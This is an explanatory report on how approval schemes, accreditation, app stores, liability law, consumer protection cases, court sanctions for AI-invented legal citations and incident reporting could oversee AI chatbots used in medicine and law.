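Germany's public health insurers report that 68 apps had entered the register by the end of 2024. Only 12 had shown a benefit when they entered, and the other 56 started with provisional places. About ten apps had left, some because their studies failed to show a benefit and others because the developer withdrew. If all of them had started with provisional places, about 18% of the provisional apps had left, and that share could still rise because some studies were unfinished.

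The evidence is better than almost anything a hospital committee sees for a chatbot. Most of the studies were randomised trials, but the developers usually ran them, many patients dropped out, and patients knew whether they had the app. People who know they have received something new may report feeling better for that reason alone.

The scheme resembles the limited trial that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend before a wide release, but BfArM does not cap the number of patients who can spend up to two years using an app that turns out not to work. An ineffective insomnia app that teaches sleep exercises mainly wastes money and time, but an ineffective tool that advises on chest pain could do much more harm.

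A general chatbot would fit the scheme badly, because a trial needs a defined group of patients and an outcome. Its model would probably also change before a 12-month study ended. A developer could submit a narrower product, such as a version that only coaches people with type 2 diabetes, and keep its model fixed during the trial.

### Accreditors, app stores and school certificates

Other approval schemes demand less evidence, and some of them examine something other than the product.

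| Scheme | Who pays for the review | What reviewers examine | What happens if approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's DiGA register | The developer | Safety, data protection and a comparative study | Insurers stop paying |
| Joint Commission accreditation | The hospital | The hospital's procedures | The hospital loses its accreditation |
| Apple's App Store | The developer, through an annual fee | The app's content, claims and privacy | The app leaves the store, but the website stays |
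| Certificates for school software | Usually the vendor | Mainly documents about design and privacy | The product loses its badge |

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance for hospitals in September 2025 on governance, privacy, monitoring, bias, training and the confidential reporting of errors. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose accreditation for ignoring it. Its focus on the organisation is close to what Zhang and colleagues wanted from regulators, but it leaves the same gap, because an accreditor who inspects a hospital will not see the chatbot on a doctor's phone. An inspector could at least ask how the hospital finds out about such tools.

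Apple reviews apps before they enter its store, including products that no hospital reviews. Its rules allow closer scrutiny of medical apps that could give inaccurate information, and it can remove an app. But a chatbot's answers come from a model on the developer's servers, and the developer can replace that model without sending Apple a new version. Apple's approval therefore covers the app but not the model. Apple also takes a share of many subscriptions sold through its store, so it earns money from the apps it reviews.

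Certificates for school software have a similar limit. Digital Promise, a US non-profit, certifies AI products whose vendors submit evidence of responsible design. The certificate can save a small district some work checking for privacy and bias problems, but it does not show that the product helps pupils learn more.

A review can still have value when the vendor pays for it. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which still rejects some of their drugs. But a drug company cannot take its application to a more lenient US regulator, whereas a software vendor that is refused one voluntary certificate can apply for another or go without. A school district or insurer could change this by accepting only certificates that require a test with pupils or patients.

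### Lawsuits and consumer protection cases

The prospect of paying damages can make a developer careful before anyone is hurt. A new EU directive will make damages easier to claim for products sold after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, software counts as a product, and its maker can be liable for injuries caused by a defect even without negligence. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the company refuses. This matters because an injured patient may have no copy of the chatbot's answer, while the developer has the logs.

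The law is less settled in the United States. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia's product liability claims against Character.AI go forward. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce a verdict on whether the chatbot was defective. The developer of a chatbot for doctors may also argue that, like a drug company, it only had to warn the doctor.

Lawsuits work best for severe injuries with a clear cause. If a chatbot's poor advice makes 10,000 people wait two extra days to see a doctor, few of them will know the advice was poor, and even fewer will find a lawyer. A hospital that monitored its patients might notice the delay in its data.

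A consumer protection agency can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. For example, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which sold consumers what it called a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence, and the order became final in February 2025. A law firm could have asked for the same tests before its first lawyer used the product.

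Institutions sometimes need this help as well. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas investigated Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals AI that summarises patients' records. At least four large Texas hospitals were already using the product, which the company advertised as making less than one severe error per 100,000 outputs. The attorney general concluded that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it measured accuracy.

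These cases punish false advertising, so they give developers a reason to promise less as well as to test more. The FTC has far fewer grounds for a case against a company that makes no claims about accuracy.

### Whether sanctions deter false citations

Court sanctions for invented citations offer the best chance to see whether punishment changes behaviour, because Damien Charlotin's database records so many of them. NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* explains that when courts choose a sanction, they aim to deter other lawyers as well as punish the offender.

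The number of cases has kept rising. At the end of 2025, Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions worldwide, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184. Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, counted the US entries that involved lawyers: 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 466, or 2.25 times the 2025 figure.

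The trend is the same in Britain. A tracker of confirmed and suspected UK cases listed 76 on September 3 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and reached 100 less than eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Rising numbers do not prove that sanctions fail. The number of cases depends on four things:

cases = filings × share written with AI × share of those with false citations × share detected

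Suppose, with invented numbers, that lawyers' use of AI tripled between 2025 and 2026 and that judges and opponents became 1.5 times as likely to notice a false citation. If lawyers took the same care as before, the number of cases would have risen to 4.5 times its 2025 level. A rise to only 2.25 times that level would mean that the share of AI-assisted filings with false citations had halved, though better tools could also have caused that fall. Sanctions have still not been strong enough to stop the total number of cases from growing.

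Penalties are usually small. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar, and the median was $3,000. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116. Suppose a lawyer who bills $300 an hour needs ten minutes to check each of 20 citations. The check takes three hours and 20 minutes, worth $1,000. If skipping it brings a 10% chance of a $3,000 penalty, the expected cost is $300. At those odds, a lawyer who cared only about money wouldn't check unless getting caught cost at least $10,000.

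Most lawyers also care about their clients, their reputation and above all their licence. In California, a sanction of $1,000 or more generally must be reported to the State Bar, which can discipline lawyers. Daily Journal notes that this applies even if the court does not itself refer the lawyer.

In 2026 a Los Angeles judge ordered a lawyer for the insurer State Farm to pay $999.99 for filing several motions that contained nonexistent cases and invented quotations. The amount was one cent below the level that triggers mandatory notice to the State Bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. Anyone could still complain to the State Bar, and the publicity was also a punishment. But the ruling avoided the automatic notice, which a lawyer would probably fear more than the fine.

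The sanction appears to come from a lawsuit by a former Los Angeles homeowner. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) reports that the homeowner's lawyers found the false material. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer who had used the AI said she believed it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. She was wrong, and the errors reached eight filings. A larger fine might not have deterred her, because she thought the citations had already been checked. A clear notice in the software that nobody had verified them could have been more effective.

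Other courts have been much harsher. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 and referred him to the State Bar. It also refused to compensate the other side, partly because that side's lawyers had not pointed out the false citations (McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion*, 2025). The refusal gives opposing lawyers a reason to check citations. A federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). The largest US figure in the database is $110,204.

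Some of this variation arises because courts are more lenient with lawyers who accept responsibility. In a case that Vaquill AI describes, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had accepted responsibility. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. This leniency may reduce deterrence a little, but it helps courts correct false filings before they rely on them.

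Courts could also make fabricated citations more likely to be caught, which usually deters people better than a larger penalty. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin mentions having built an automated reference checker. A court could run a similar tool on every brief at filing and return those with citations that do not exist. This would protect people without lawyers as much as banks, and solo lawyers would get the same check as large firms. A person would still need to check whether briefs describe real cases accurately.

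Medicine has no equivalent, because a chatbot's wrong answer to a doctor is private and nobody in the room benefits from exposing it.

### Shared incident reports

The US system for reporting harm from medical devices depends on institutions. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but doctors' offices are exempt. If AI software is not legally a device, neither its developer nor the hospital has to report anything under those rules.

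The public AI Incident Database accepts reports about any kind of AI. Its *Incident 1073*, for example, records a $31,000 sanction against two law firms over a brief with faulty AI-generated citations. The database is useful for finding harms that have already reached a court or newspaper. It is unlikely to include a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught, although such near misses are more common than injuries and can reveal the same faults.

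A useful report on a chatbot would record the product and version, the question without the patient's identity, the answer, and what happened next. Somebody would also have to read the reports and have the power to make the developer respond. The developer could read them, but it would have a reason to blame faults on users, so an independent body should at least see the same reports.

Doctors who use unapproved AI accounts have a strong reason not to report errors, because doing so would reveal that they broke their hospital's rules. US aviation faced a similar problem. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise them for unintentional violations they report promptly. A medical version would need the hospital as well as the regulator to offer similar protection,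 because the hospital can dismiss the doctor.
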